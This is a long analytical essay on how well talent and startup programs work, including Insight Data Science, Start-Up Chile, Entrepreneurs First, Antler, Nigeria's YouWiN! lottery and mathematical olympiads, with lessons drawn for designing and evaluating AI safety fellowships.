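Insight published a list of its data science alumni, and at least two people scraped it. According to *Analysis of Insight Data Science Fellows* (2018), the first, who later became a fellow, found 794 names and could read the backgrounds of 726. Of those, 65% had recently finished a PhD and 29% came from a postdoc, a temporary research post that usually pays much less than industry. About 18% had gone into senior positions.

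*Insight Data Science Fellows*, by an applicant whom Insight had rejected, also covers 794 people. Almost a third had studied physics or astrophysics, and a tenth neuroscience. Nearly half came from 20 universities, and one in six fellows came from Stanford or Berkeley. Many would surely have found good jobs without Insight, though perhaps not in data science or not that year. The list is too incomplete to confirm the placement rate, because Insight had reportedly stopped updating it and was advertising more than 1,400 fellows at the time.

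*My Experience with Insight Fellowship* describes the same applicant's three failed attempts to get in during 2019, which included five interviews. The applicant had a doctorate in political science and only a few months of Python, and concluded that fellows had to be experienced in data science before they started. The people who did get in fit that description. The 2017 fellow had spent eight months on online courses and meetups beforehand. Li was already taking an online master's degree in computer science, and got in on a second attempt after doing more data projects.

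After the rejections, the applicant did their own version of the program at home, building a model of first-day share prices for newly listed companies in about four weeks. Anyone with a laptop could copy that part of Insight, but not the company visits.

### Skill or introductions

Silburt thought he probably wouldn't have got the Bloomberg job without Insight's connections, although he was already qualified for it. No company that interviewed him asked about his Insight project after the first presentation. Another astrophysicist left the same department about two months later for one of Insight's partner companies, after applying for jobs while still employed. But a member of Silburt's Insight group had searched for work for six months without success before the program, and was among the first to find a job after it. These individual cases can't show how large Insight's effect was, but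 they suggest where to look for it.

The program could have been worth the fee even if it taught very little. The companies Klamka spoke to were rejecting people they believed to be nearly ready, because finding out which ones would succeed took more time than they had. A doctorate in neuroscience doesn't show a hiring manager whether its holder can query a database or finish a project in two weeks. A working tool and a five-minute talk give a rough idea, and a manager can watch several presentations in an afternoon. The alumni list fits this account. The 794 fellows had gone to 383 employers, 72% of which had hired only one, and a company that needs one data scientist has little reason to learn how to judge physicists. In SimpleLeadership's *What is it like to be an Insight Data Science Fellow?*, a manager who hired several fellows wrote that he or she valued being able to meet them early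 in each session.

Insight may also have caused less displacement than an ordinary recruiter. An early member of its team, writing for the venture capital firm Version One, argues that hiring software engineers as data scientists just moves scarce people around, while PhDs were an untapped supply.

The main doubt is how long that argument stayed true. In 2012 few employers knew how to judge a physicist. By 2019 hundreds of companies had hired one, and universities were granting degrees in data science. The rejected applicant had talked to fellows from 2013 and 2017 for whom Insight had made a difference, and to a more recent one who finished the program and couldn't find a job. A service that explains an unfamiliar credential to employers should lose value as they get used to it. The same could happen to safety fellowships if employers get better at judging applicants themselves. A separate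 doubt is that practice interviews can help a fellow beat an equally good candidate without giving the employer a better worker.

Insight turned away thousands of applicants a year, so it could have settled much of this by tracking those it narrowly rejected. It was also big enough to run an admission lottery. If 88% of 300 lottery winners and 80% of 300 losers found data jobs, the 95% confidence interval on the 8-point difference would run from about 2 to 14 points.

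A study would need four groups to separate the effect of the skills fellows learn from the effect of introductions to companies. One group would get both the seven project weeks and the company visits, one only the project weeks, one only the visits, and one neither. If people who got only the visits did as well as full fellows, the project weeks added little.

Insight told employers that its alumni stayed in their roles 60% longer than "candidates sourced elsewhere", which compares people who passed a highly selective admissions process with people who didn't. *Request to Share* (Benson, 2020), an email from Insight's admissions staff dated July 7, 2020, said that Insight's new support after the program helped fellows get jobs 40% faster. The same email said that Insight had introduced the support that summer, so hardly anyone could have finished a job search with it by then.

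### Similar programs

The Data Incubator, based in New York and Washington, also trained PhDs without charging them, and set applicants a coding and data challenge before interviewing them. A fellow's account in *Review of The Data Incubator data science bootcamp* (2017) is less favorable than most accounts of Insight. The program did lead to a job, but the fellow probably could have got one anyway, and had more interviews from outside the program than through it. The fellow reported that staff routinely encouraged people to apply for jobs they didn't want, and locked one person out of the system for declining a bad offer. If the program earned its money from placements, as Insight did, a fellow who held out for a better offer cost it money. Insight had the same incentive but did not always act on it. When Silburt already had an offer that would have earned Insight its commission, a program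 director still pushed Bloomberg to move faster because Silburt preferred to work there.

Two British programs, S2DS (Science to Data Science) and the fellowship run by ASI (later renamed Faculty), had PhDs work on projects for companies. Such a project gives an employer weeks of evidence about a person, whereas Insight's standard format gave it five minutes and an interview.

### What happened after the pandemic began

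Insight was still free to fellows shortly before the pandemic. USC Viterbi's *Insight Fellows Program*, a notice to engineering students apparently from early 2020, describes the program as "fully funded by top companies". By that summer, fellows who found a relevant job paying at least $90,000 within six months owed Insight $24,000, or 12% of their gross income for two years. At the average starting salary of about $127,000, the income share comes to roughly $30,500. The timing suggests that employers had stopped providing enough money, but Insight said publicly only that the fees would fund services for alumni.

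COVID-19 more clearly explains other changes. Insight moved all its sessions online and, citing the uncertainty of the pandemic, suspended its security and product management programs and its Toronto site. Benson's July email still offered security and Toronto. *Request to Share* (Childress, 2020), a similar email from October, omits both. The two emails give the same 88% placement rate, so the figure is probably a poor measure of how fellows were faring in 2020.

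The October email invited applications for a remote session starting on January 19, 2021. The Data Incubator was recruiting for 2021 at the same time, according to *Data Incubator Fellowship Program 2021* (Ogar, 2020). Course Report's *Insight Data Science* lists Insight as no longer running or accepting students, but gives no date or reason for the closure. It is unclear whether the January session was the last, or whether the pandemic, the new fees or a more crowded job market ended the program.

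The new fees charged to fellows would not have protected Insight from a hiring freeze. Like the earlier company fees, they were due only when a fellow was hired, so the program's income still fell whenever employers stopped recruiting. A safety fellowship funded by grants can keep running through a freeze, but its staff won't see from its income that fellows are struggling to find jobs.

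## Startup accelerators

A startup accelerator takes in a group of new companies for a fixed period, usually about three months. It gives the founders mentoring and often some money, and usually ends with a day of pitches to investors. *Do Accelerators Work?* (Hallen, Cohen and Bingham, 2019) traces the format to Y Combinator, which ran its first program over the summer of 2005 because its founders wanted to work with undergraduates. Y Combinator gave each startup about as much as a graduate student's summer stipend. Techstars followed in 2007 and added mentoring by local entrepreneurs and investors. By around 2012, a typical accelerator invested $15,000 to $20,000 in each company in return for 6% to 8% of its shares. Top programs received 1,000 to 2,000 applications per cohort and interviewed the finalists for 10 to 30 minutes.

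Accelerators closely resemble safety fellowships in design, including the talk at the end. They are easier to study because companies leave public traces, such as funding announcements and working websites, whether or not a program admitted them. Researchers can use these to follow rejected applicants without surveying them. But the traces are only early signs of success, since a founder who has learned to pitch may raise more money without having a better company.

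### Two cutoffs at Start-Up Chile

The Chilean government launched Start-Up Chile in 2010 to attract young, ambitious companies from around the world. Each cohort of about 100 startups moves to Santiago for six months. Each startup gets about $40,000 and space in a shared office, and the government takes no shares in return. *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) uses the admissions records of seven cohorts, with 3,258 applicants and 616 participants.

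Three to five outside experts scored each application, and a government agency normally admitted the top 100. The program assigned the experts at random and no expert saw every application, so it would have been hard for anyone to lift a favourite just above the cutoff. The agency did not follow the ranking strictly, because it preferred early-stage companies in industries that were new to Chile. Some startups also turned down their places. Among applicants within 50 ranks of the cutoff, being above it raised the chance of taking part by about 30 percentage points, which makes the study design a fuzzy regression discontinuity.

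From the fourth cohort on, participants could also compete for a place in what Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee call the entrepreneurship school. About 80% did so, and 59 of those 276 participants, about a fifth, got in. Founders in the school had half-hour meetings each month with staff, other founders and industry experts, where they set goals and reported on their progress. They also represented the program at public events, met prominent guests, and appeared on its website. Classes were not the main part of the school.

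To get into the school, founders pitched for five minutes to a panel that scored them out of 5. The program had no official pass mark, but staff told the researchers they generally rejected anyone below 3.6. This is consistent with the records, in which the school admitted 8% of startups scoring between 3.1 and 3.5 and 54% of those scoring between 3.6 and 4.0.

The table shows estimated effects on whether a startup raised money from specialist investors, as recorded online. The intervals come from the published standard errors.

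| Comparison | Simple gap (points) | Estimate at the cutoff (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and office space, against no program | 6.2 | −0.5 | −18 to 17 |
| School plus cash and office space, against cash and office space alone | 9.1 | 21.0 | −2 to 44 |

In the first row, about 7.6% of the basic program's participants raised money, compared with 1.4% of other applicants. This gap disappears at the cutoff, as would be expected if the program had picked startups that were going to raise money anyway. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Seven other versions of it, using different ranges of applicants and different curves, run from −4.7 to 8.8 percentage points. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee argue that their sample was big enough to detect an effect in most versions. That is hard to accept here, because only an effect of about 17 points would have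 been statistically significant, and just 2.6% of all applicants raised this kind of money.

The estimate is imprecise partly because admission followed the scores only loosely. Attendance jumped by only 0.3 at the cutoff, and dividing the jump in outcomes by 0.3 more than triples any error in that jump. A safety fellowship would learn much more from its own cutoff if it followed its scores strictly, at least near the cutoff.

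Crossing the 3.6 cutoff raised attendance at the school by 52 percentage points and funding by about 11. Dividing 11 by 0.52 gives the 21 points in the table. The researchers estimate that the school tripled the average amount raised, from $37,000 to $112,000, and doubled the number of employees, from 0.9 to 1.8. It had no detectable effect on survival.

These results are weaker than they look. Staff knew the scores when they chose the students and did not have to follow the 3.6 cutoff, so they may have let in the startups they already thought most promising. Startups just above the cutoff were also more likely to have raised money before the program, mostly from people such as family and friends. The researchers adjusted for this, but a valid cutoff should not produce such a jump. Most of the results based on online records are significant only at the 10% level, and two of the six main results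 are no longer significant even at that level if a single startup is left out. The paper discloses that Leatherbee was on the program's advisory board at the time.

The estimate at the cutoff is also more than twice the simple gap, which is odd because selection usually makes the simple gap too big. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee suggest that startups near the cutoff gained more than the best pitchers, who already knew more. Chance is at least as good an explanation, given how wide the interval is.

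The paper's main conclusion is that schooling helps and that cash and office space alone don't. The direct evidence for a difference is weak, because the two estimates are about 21 points apart and the margin of error on that difference is about 29 points if their errors are independent. Experiments that awarded cash to entrepreneurs by lottery are better evidence of what money does alone.

González-Uribe and Reyes (2019), in *Identifying and Boosting "Gazelles"*, provide some support for the other half of the conclusion. They found that a Colombian accelerator that offered training, advice and visibility but no cash increased high growth. Their method would suit fellowships. The accelerator assigned judges to applications at random, and some judges scored more generously than others, so equally good applicants could have different chances of getting in. Comparing applicants who drew generous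 judges with those who drew harsh ones is therefore close to comparing applicants admitted and rejected by lottery. A program that already assigns its reviewers at random could make this comparison without changing whom it admits.

### Training that leads founders to quit

Accelerators increasingly say they want weak companies to fail faster, as well as strong ones to grow. Bailey, Fehder and colleagues (2024) tested whether training has either effect in *Learning to Quit?*, a randomized trial of 553 science and technology startups in 12 US co-working spaces. The training resembled the teaching in an accelerator, although none of the spaces was one. It condensed a business-school course on entrepreneurship into six weekly four-hour sessions. The researchers offered it to randomly chosen startups within each space. They paid every startup $1,000 to answer surveys, and about 80% of the surviving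 startups were still answering after two years.

After three years, 26% of the startups in the training group were still operating, compared with 34% of the control group. Startups in the training group closed about 105 days sooner on average. A funder who judged the course by survival would conclude that it did harm.

But closing a company can be the right decision. Suppose a founder could earn $120,000 next year in a job, while another year on her startup would give her a 5% chance of owning a stake worth $1 million. The extra year is worth $50,000 on average, so by this measure she should quit. If she mistakenly thinks the chance is 20%, she will expect $200,000 and carry on. A course that shows her how fast investors expect companies to grow could correct her estimate and save her a year.

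The same course could also scare off founders with good prospects. To find out which had happened, Bailey and colleagues looked at funding. Comparing only the surviving startups would be misleading, because training changed which startups survived, so the survivors are no longer randomized groups. Suppose each group has 100 startups, and 10 in each will raise venture capital whatever happens. If 34 startups survive in the control group, 10 of 34, or 29%, are funded. If training leads eight more startups to close, none of which would have raised money, 10 of 26, or 38%, are funded. Training would appear to raise a survivor's chance of funding by 9 points, even though the same number of startups raised money in each group.

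Bailey and colleagues avoid this problem by also comparing all the startups they randomized, whether or not they closed. The offer of training raised the chance of getting venture capital by 8.5 to 10 percentage points and a startup's peak number of employees by 21% to 28%. Closing weak companies or discouraging everyone equally cannot by itself produce these gains, so training must have helped some startups raise money, although it might have done so by improving their pitches.

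The trial can't show that the right companies closed. A few startups produce most of the value in the industry, so persuading one that would have become very successful to close could do more harm than many sensible closures do good. Bailey and colleagues accept that some of the closed companies might have succeeded, and that society might prefer founders to persist even when it is bad for them. Trained startups may also have displaced others, if investors backed them instead.

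Founders in the training group whose startups closed were 9 to 11 percentage points less likely to start another company straight away. They may have become more realistic about entrepreneurship. However, the comparison includes only founders whose companies had closed, so it has the same flaw as comparing only survivors.

A safety fellowship could easily have a similar effect. A physicist might spend ten weeks on alignment research, find that she is not very good at it, and go back to physics. This saves her years and saves the field a salary. But it also lowers the fellowship's placement rate, so a program that wants a high rate has a reason to encourage her to stay. Fellowships could at least record how many people leave, why they leave and what they do instead. Fellowships would need a comparison group to learn whether the program caused people to leave, and some measure of how well those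 people would have done in the field to learn whether leaving was a good idea.

### Two questions a month

The Start-Up Chile school combined advice, contacts, publicity and regular reporting, so the original study could not show which mattered. *Structured Accountability and New Venture Performance* (Leatherbee, Gonzalez-Uribe and Kausel, 2024) tested reporting separately in a randomized trial with 361 startups at the same accelerator. Under the trial's preregistered plan, Garg's *Study of the effectiveness of acceleration mechanisms for start-ups* (2016), a computer would assign half of each cohort to the treatment.

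Every startup had roughly one meeting a month, alternating between a panel of industry experts and a small group of other founders. Founders in the treatment group were also asked to name their most important tasks to do before the next meeting and to report how they had got on with the last ones. The control group had the same meetings without these questions. The trial therefore measured the value of accountability alone, not the value of the experts or peers. Other experiments have tested the effect of peers by randomly assigning founders to one another at startup bootcamps.

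The questions changed the meetings. Innovation Growth Lab's *Should entrepreneurs be supervised?* (2022), an account by one of the researchers, reports that founders in the treatment group committed to 2.8 times more tasks than those in the control group, who volunteered 1.4 tasks per session. But the treatment group's startups did no better on average.

This makes a large benefit from accountability unlikely, but a modest one is still plausible. According to the registered plan, the trial could reliably detect only effects of 0.33 standard deviations or more. In the earlier study, the entire school had estimated effects of about 0.3 standard deviations on funding and employment. The trial could therefore have missed an effect as large as the whole school's, and asking two questions a month would presumably have a smaller effect.

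Leatherbee and his co-authors then looked for differences between founders. Those with less formal education seemed to gain from the questions, while those with more gained nothing or even did worse. *Better Flee From Freedom?* (Leatherbee, González-Uribe and Kausel, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes this analysis as post hoc, and the 2024 version calls the evidence "suggestive". Both descriptions are fair. If the founders divide evenly by education, each half has about 180 startups, and the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect in either half rises to about 0.47 standard deviations. An unplanned split can also produce a difference by chance, especially if the researchers could have divided founders in many other ways.

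Founders wanted nearly the opposite of what seemed to help them. More educated founders asked for more accountability, while less educated founders preferred less. Innovation Growth Lab still suggests that accelerators might adopt the practice because founders like it. That may be a good enough reason for something that requires so few resources. But as with the ratings in the US employment programs, fellows' enthusiasm for weekly check-ins would not show that the check-ins improve their research.

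### Selecting, signaling or teaching

Start-Up Chile differs considerably from the accelerators that made the format famous. Hallen and colleagues doubted that leading accelerators and their best applicants would agree to a randomized trial, so they asked accelerators for lists of applicants they had nearly accepted. Three well-regarded US accelerators provided lists covering four cohorts from 2011 and 2012. Of more than 3,100 applicants, 45 startups got in and 217 came close. One director recalled a seven-and-a-half-hour meeting to choose between finalists.

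The accelerators had not ranked these finalists, so the researchers could not use a regression discontinuity. They estimated each startup's chance of acceptance, p, from its recorded traits, and gave accepted startups a weight of 1/p and rejected startups a weight of 1/(1 − p). For example, an accepted startup with a 20% chance of acceptance gets a weight of 5, and so does a rejected startup with an 80% chance. Giving more weight to unlikely acceptances and rejections makes the two groups alike on the recorded traits.

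Over the next two to three years, participants in one cohort raised 171% more money than comparable startups that narrowly missed admission, and those in two others raised 47% more. The fourth cohort showed no significant effect on funding, even though the same accelerator ran one of the successful cohorts a year later. In all four cohorts, participants were 21 to 35 percentage points more likely to still be operating or to have been bought. These numbers are rough, because each cohort had about 11 startups and one or two companies could change the result.

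The comparison is close to fair if the finalists were as hard to tell apart as the directors believed, but there is some reason to doubt that they were. A finalist's estimated chance of taking part was 69% if it had a founder who had previously raised venture capital, and 14% if it didn't. Weighting can correct for this difference because the researchers recorded it, but it can't correct for anything the directors noticed in those seven and a half hours that the researchers didn't record.

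Hallen and colleagues also examined whether the accelerators had taught founders something or only given them a well-known name that signaled quality to investors. Such a signal should help most when investors have little else to judge a startup by. But participation raised funding more for startups that already had an experienced founder or many website visitors, so the researchers conclude that signaling was probably not the main cause.

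This is reasonable evidence, but its strength depends on what else startups gained from the accelerator's name. Investors may come to a pitch day because of the name and then choose the startups with experienced founders. The name would then help the strongest companies most, even if no one had learned anything from the program.

The case that accelerators help founders by teaching them relies more on interviews. The researchers conducted over 70 with founders, mentors and directors at eight early accelerators. They attribute the benefit to founders consulting intensively with many different people in a short time, which can show them new possibilities and stop them from pursuing bad ones. They also found that participants were more likely to start working on their companies full-time, although this did not seem to explain the gains. Going full-time could matter more in a fellowship, because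 the stipend may be what allows someone to try full-time research.

### Applicants worldwide

*Poised for growth* (Assenova and Amit, 2024) applied the same weighting to a much larger and more typical set of programs, covering 23,364 applicants to 408 accelerators between 2013 and 2019. Of these applicants, 8,580 passed the first screening and 4,020 took part. A year later, participants were 3.4 percentage points more likely to have raised venture capital than other startups that had passed the first screening. That is a large difference, since only about 3% of startups in the sample raised any. Participants also had more revenue and more employees.

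The sample's size doesn't solve the selection problem. Passing a first screening is a much lower bar than reaching the final round at a top accelerator, and the programs then chose from this group using interviews and other information missing from the data. Assenova and Amit acknowledge in a footnote that their estimates partly reflect which startups the accelerators selected and which decided to take part. Reassuringly, they got similar results when they compared only startups that had reached the final stage, but some of those may have dropped out for reasons related to how well they were doing.

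Assenova and Amit's results imply that accelerator participants raised about 1.8 times as much funding as non-participants on average, not $1.8 million more, as the paper states. Their model estimates the logarithm of funding, so the coefficient of 0.588 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.8.

The estimates for different kinds of program are even less believable. Participants in programs that held pitch events were 28 points more likely to raise venture capital than participants elsewhere, and for programs that provided funding the difference was 94.5 points. The second figure is impossible when so few startups raised anything. The model already adjusts for each program separately, which leaves little information for estimating the effect of features shared by all of a program's participants. Accelerators probably differ a lot in how much they help, as the four cohorts studied by Hallen and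 colleagues suggest, but these figures can't show which features to copy.

### Which founders gain most

The accelerator studies give conflicting evidence on whether strong applicants gain less than weaker ones, as Per Scholas assumes in its admissions policy. Hallen and colleagues found larger funding gains for startups with experienced founders, and González-Uribe and Reyes found that the Colombian program helped innovative founders reach their potential but did not turn poor ideas into good ones. But in the trial by Bailey and colleagues, funding gains were larger for founders who had never started a company or been responsible for a budget. The accountability trial also suggested larger gains for less educated founders. All of these findings except the Colombian one are comparisons between subgroups, which are usually much less reliable than a study's main finding.

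The programs may have offered different things. Someone who has already run a company would learn little from a 24-hour course on the basics, while a meeting with a leading investor is most useful to a founder with something to show. If the same is true of research, a fellowship that mainly teaches an introductory curriculum should favour newcomers, and one that mainly offers time with senior researchers should favour applicants who can already use it. A fellowship could test this by scoring everyone who qualifies for an admission lottery before the draw, then comparing winners with losers to see whether admission helped high scorers or low scorers more. It would probably need to combine several cohorts to get a clear answer.

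## Programs that back individuals before they have a project

Most accelerators choose among people who have already started a company. Entrepreneurs First (EF), which Alice Bentinck and Matt Clifford founded in 2011, admits individuals who may have neither an idea nor a co-founder, and invests only if they find both. Antler does much the same in countries from Sweden to Kenya. A safety fellowship that admits people before they have a research project takes a similar risk, though it won't own a share of what they produce.

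### From strangers to companies

Entrepreneurs First (EF) gives everyone it admits in London £6,000 for living or company costs. It takes no shares in return, and participants who leave without further investment owe nothing. The first stage lasts 12 weeks. Participants look for a partner, try out an idea together, and split up if it isn't working. *Entrepreneur First London* (gregario, 2019), written by a former participant, describes having about 45 one-to-one coffees in the first 15 working days. At the end of the stage, the remaining teams pitch to an investment committee. If the committee accepts a team, EF invests $125,000 for 8% of the company and offers another $125,000, which converts into shares at the company's next funding round. The team then moves to San Francisco for 12 more weeks and pitches to outside investors.

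Entrepreneurs First (EF) admits few applicants, and most participants drop out during the program. In 2022 Clifford told Reid Hoffman, whose firm had invested in EF, that about 20,000 people applied in a typical year and EF admitted a few hundred. EF advertises that 80% of participants find a co-founder within eight weeks, but many of these pairs don't last. Castillo, in *My Experience at Entrepreneur First*, reports that one cohort formed 49 teams, of which 13 pitched to the committee. Roughly half the participants had no team at the end of the first stage.

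Antler's numbers look similar. Guedes (2026) reports in *Here comes the next gen of Australian startups* that Antler chose 57 founders from about 2,000 applicants for a ten-week residency, and that less than 1% of applicants get investment, which would be fewer than 20 of the 57. In the UK, Antler pays £125,000 for 8.5% of a company and adds £85,000 that converts into shares later. According to City AM's *Antler bets on the UK's next generation of founders*, 13 startups from the April 2026 cohort received £2.7 million in total, which fits those terms. Antler described its London cohorts in 2025 as having 80 to 100 founders. If the 2026 cohort was as large and each startup had two or three founders, between a quarter and a half of the participants got funding.

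Antler uses the weeks before the committee meets partly as a long selection test. It says this lets it judge "a founder in action as opposed to a pitch deck". Its Disrupt program shortens the test to four weeks, then offers $250,000 for 10% of the company and a further $150,000 (Jonsson, 2026, *The Antler Disrupt Deal*).

Neither organization publishes what happened to everyone it admitted. Entrepreneurs First announced in March 2026 that its companies were worth over $16 billion, up from $3 billion in 2021. But Sifted, a news site that covers European startups, had put the total at more than $4 billion in 2021, so these figures are rough. Lewin (2026), in *Entrepreneurs First crowned a unicorn following $200m fundraise*, reports that EF had not yet begun to sell its stakes, so the gains are also mostly unrealized.

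Sifted's article comes closest to giving a success rate. About one in ten of the companies on EF's website had reached at least Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital. Many of the others were still young. The list covers companies, so it leaves out participants who never formed a team.

### Grants with few conditions

The Thiel Fellowship pays young people to build something instead of going to college. The Thiel Foundation gives each fellow in its 2026 class $250,000 over two years. The class has 12 people (Specter, *Meet the 2026 Thiel Fellows*, 2026), and there were more than 300 fellows before them (Chowdhry, *Thiel Foundation*, 2026). Fellows promise to work on their projects full-time, and they also get mentoring and introductions.

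Emergent Ventures, which the economist Tyler Cowen started in 2018 at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, also makes grants to individuals, many of them young. It takes no shares, and its winners don't have to join a cohort or complete a course.

The Thiel Fellowship and Emergent Ventures have to judge people mostly on what they did before applying. Entrepreneur First can watch someone for 12 weeks, at a cost of £6,000 plus staff time and office space, before committing most of its money. But the other two programs can support work that would never become a company, or that would look unpromising after 12 weeks.

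### When a few successes carry the total

When Sifted wrote about EF's portfolio of more than 500 startups, the insurance software company Tractable was worth €909 million, about a quarter of the portfolio's total value. Antler's portfolio includes Lovable, a Swedish AI company that reached a $1 billion valuation in eight months, according to Fortune (2026). When outcomes are this uneven, a program can be a good use of money even if nearly everyone in it gains nothing.

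Suppose a program spends $5 million a year on 100 people. Without it, one of them would create something worth $20 million. With it, two would, and the other 98 would still create nothing of value. The program adds $20 million a year, four times its cost, although it changes the outcome for only one person in 100.

Suppose an evaluator tests the program with an admission lottery that has 100 winners and 100 losers. On average, two winners and one loser would succeed, but by chance the winners would do no better than the losers about 39% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about 2,300 people in each group, which would take 23 years of cohorts.

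Comparing the average value created is even less reliable. If one of the losers founded a company worth $1 billion, the losers' average would rise by $10 million. The true effect of the program is only $200,000 per person, so an excellent program would look disastrous.

An evaluator can get a clearer answer by counting something more common, such as companies with at least ten employees. But a program could produce many more small companies without producing more large ones. Safety fellowships face the same choice. If a few researchers do most of the valuable work, a fellowship could justify its whole budget by helping one of them, and its placement rate would barely change.

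EF's 8% stakes give it a reason to look for extreme successes. Their value has no upper limit, unlike the payments under Lambda School's income share agreements, so one company as successful as Tractable is worth more to EF than dozens of modest ones. But like those agreements and Insight's hiring fees, the stakes pay just as much for people who would have succeeded anyway.

Most of the people who make sacrifices to join these programs won't benefit. EF staff at least warned gregario's cohort on the first day that most of them wouldn't make it to the end. gregario gave up about three months and left without a co-founder, but valued the contacts enough to do the program again.

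### Nigeria's business plan lottery

YouWiN! (Youth Enterprise with Innovation in Nigeria) was a government competition for people aged 40 or under who wanted to start or expand a business. It tested whether large grants help promising entrepreneurs, on a scale that EF or the Thiel Fellowship could hardly match. Entrants needed a business plan, so it didn't test whether backing people before they have a project works.

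*Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie, 2017) covers the competition's first year, which attracted almost 24,000 applications. Scorers picked 6,000 applicants for four days of training, and about 4,500 then submitted full plans. The organizers chose 480 of the 2,400 semifinalists as winners on merit and another 720 by lottery. After a few disqualifications and replacements, McKenzie compared 729 lottery winners with 1,112 losers. Both groups had received the training, so the trial measures the effect of winning a grant, which averaged about $50,000.

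| Outcome | Losers after 3 years | Gain from winning, 3 years | Gain from winning, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New applicants running a business | 54% | 37 points | 24 points |
| New applicants with 10 or more workers | 11% | 23 points | 11 points |
| Workers per new applicant | 3.8 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Existing businesses still running | 76% | 20 points | 10 points |
| Existing businesses with 10 or more workers | 17% | 21 points | 13 points |
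| Workers per existing business | 5.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

These effects are very large, and the evidence for them doesn't come only from what winners told the survey team. When interviewers visited businesses after three years, they counted an average of about three workers for winners who had applied with new ideas, and one for losers. The gains shrank by the fifth year, when Nigeria was in a severe recession, but remained substantial. McKenzie estimates that the program created about 7,000 jobs after three years, at a cost of $8,538 each. Both figures include merit winners, whose gains he estimated by matching. For the lottery winners alone, the cost was about $9,600 per job. Some of the jobs may have come at the expense of competitors, which he couldn't fully check because he had little data on businesses outside the competition.

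Skewed outcomes such as profits are much harder to measure. After three years, new applicants who won were earning about 20,000 naira a month more than the losers, who averaged 114,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 22,000 less than the losers to about 63,000 more, even though McKenzie capped the most extreme profits. Measures that give less weight to very high profits show clear gains, but largely because more winners had a business at all.

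The winners had no more mentors or business contacts than the losers, and no more confidence in their abilities. They used the grant to buy equipment and stock and to hire people. Most winners couldn't otherwise have afforded this, since in any given year fewer than 3% of the losers with new business ideas got a formal loan, and about as few got outside investment. That may be why cash worked here, whereas the Start-Up Chile study found no clear effect from cash and office space. A $250,000 grant probably makes less difference to a 20-year-old whom investors already want to fund.

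### Can judges find the few?

McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* uses the same competition to test whether anyone could have predicted which businesses would succeed. The plans averaged 13,000 words, and twenty judges with experience of Nigerian business had scored them, typically spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. The paper compares the scores with results three years later, separately for winners and non-winners because the grants themselves had changed the results.

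Among non-winners, higher scores did not predict survival, employment, sales or profits. Among winners, they predicted employment slightly, but the relationship weakened once the researchers accounted for the size of the grant. The judges' separate mark for their overall impression of a business predicted these outcomes no better.

Simple facts about the applicants predicted who would be running a business after three years a little better than the judges' scores did. About 59% of the non-winners in the test sample were running one, so guessing that everyone was would have been right that often. Predictions from the judges' scores were no more accurate. Predictions from a short test of abstract reasoning were right 67% of the time, and those from the best of three machine learning methods, which could choose from 566 pieces of information, were right 66% of the time.

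Programs such as EF care more about finding the most successful businesses. Picking a tenth of the businesses at random would find 10% of those that ended up in the top tenth by employment or profits. Picking those with the highest judges' scores found 13% to 16%, and the statistical models typically found about 20%. The differences between these methods mean little, because each test sample had only about 21 top businesses, so finding one more raises the result by about five percentage points.

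Judges may still be useful. These judges had already rejected most applicants before writing the scores, and the weakest of those may have been easier to spot. They also saw anonymous documents and never met the entrepreneurs. EF's staff see people persuade customers, drop bad ideas and fall out with their partners, which could be more informative than a plan. EF and Antler could check by tracking the teams their committees turn down. If those teams do as well as the funded ones, after allowing for the effect of the funding, then watching teams for 12 weeks hasn't much helped the committees choose.

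The judges' scores also didn't predict who would gain most from a grant, though the judges had only been asked to predict success. After three years, the grant had helped high and low scorers about equally. If a safety fellowship's scores are similarly uninformative, it could fill its last places by lottery with almost no loss of quality, and doing so would let it measure the program's treatment effect. MATS has at least begun to check how well its application data predict fellows' performance.

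### People whom project funding misses

Funders who ask for a project can't support somebody who would be good at research or business but hasn't started. Clifford argued to Hoffman that many such people live in places where ambitious graduates become bankers or civil servants, and know nobody who would start a company with them. He conceded that the argument is weaker in Silicon Valley, where people hear about startups so often that anyone who has never considered founding one probably wouldn't be good at it.

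Entrepreneurs First (EF) now has full-time scouts at Stanford, MIT and Berkeley, and looks for people who have already built products, organizations or startups. These people may be more likely to succeed, but they are also more likely to start a company without EF. A safety fellowship faces a similar trade-off between recruiting at universities with large AI safety groups and recruiting where few people have heard of the field.

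EF says it helps build companies that "would not otherwise exist". This is often true in a narrow sense, because two strangers who met at EF would probably not have founded that company without it. John Flynn, whose startup Sonantic was bought by Spotify, credits EF for this reason. But without EF he might have founded a different company with someone else.

Famous alumni are even weaker evidence. Fortune (2025) credits the Thiel Fellowship with more than $100 billion in business value and names the founders of Figma and Scale AI among its fellows. That comes to over $300 million per fellow, but the fellowship set out to find exceptional young people, some of whom would have built large companies without it.

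Selection can explain such a record even if judges can't pick winners. Among the YouWiN! losers who had applied with new business ideas, 11% employed at least ten people three years later, compared with about 0.4% of all Nigerian businesses. The competition had attracted unusually capable people and screened them once before the final choice. An attractive program can therefore have impressive alumni even if its final choices are no better than random. To learn whether its fellowship helps, the Thiel Foundation would need to compare its fellows with the finalists it rejected.

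EF could test its central claim, that it turns people into founders, by assigning some of its places by lottery and comparing how many winners and losers start a company within two years. It wouldn't have to wait decades for enough billion-dollar companies to emerge. With 100 people in each group, if 50% of winners and 20% of losers started companies, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

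## Mathematical olympiads and talent searches

Clifford justified Entrepreneurs First by arguing that many capable people never start a company because nobody around them does. A safety fellowship that recruits outside the usual universities relies on a similar assumption. Testing it would require finding able people before they chose a career, measuring their ability the same way everywhere, and following them for decades. Mathematics comes closest to allowing this, because teenagers from more than 100 countries now take the same exam every year.

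### What an olympiad score predicts

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest in which high-school students try to solve six problems worth seven points each. Each country sends up to six students, whom it normally picks through its own competitions. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) looked up the later doctorates, publications and citations in mathematics of all 4,710 people who last competed between 1981 and 2000.

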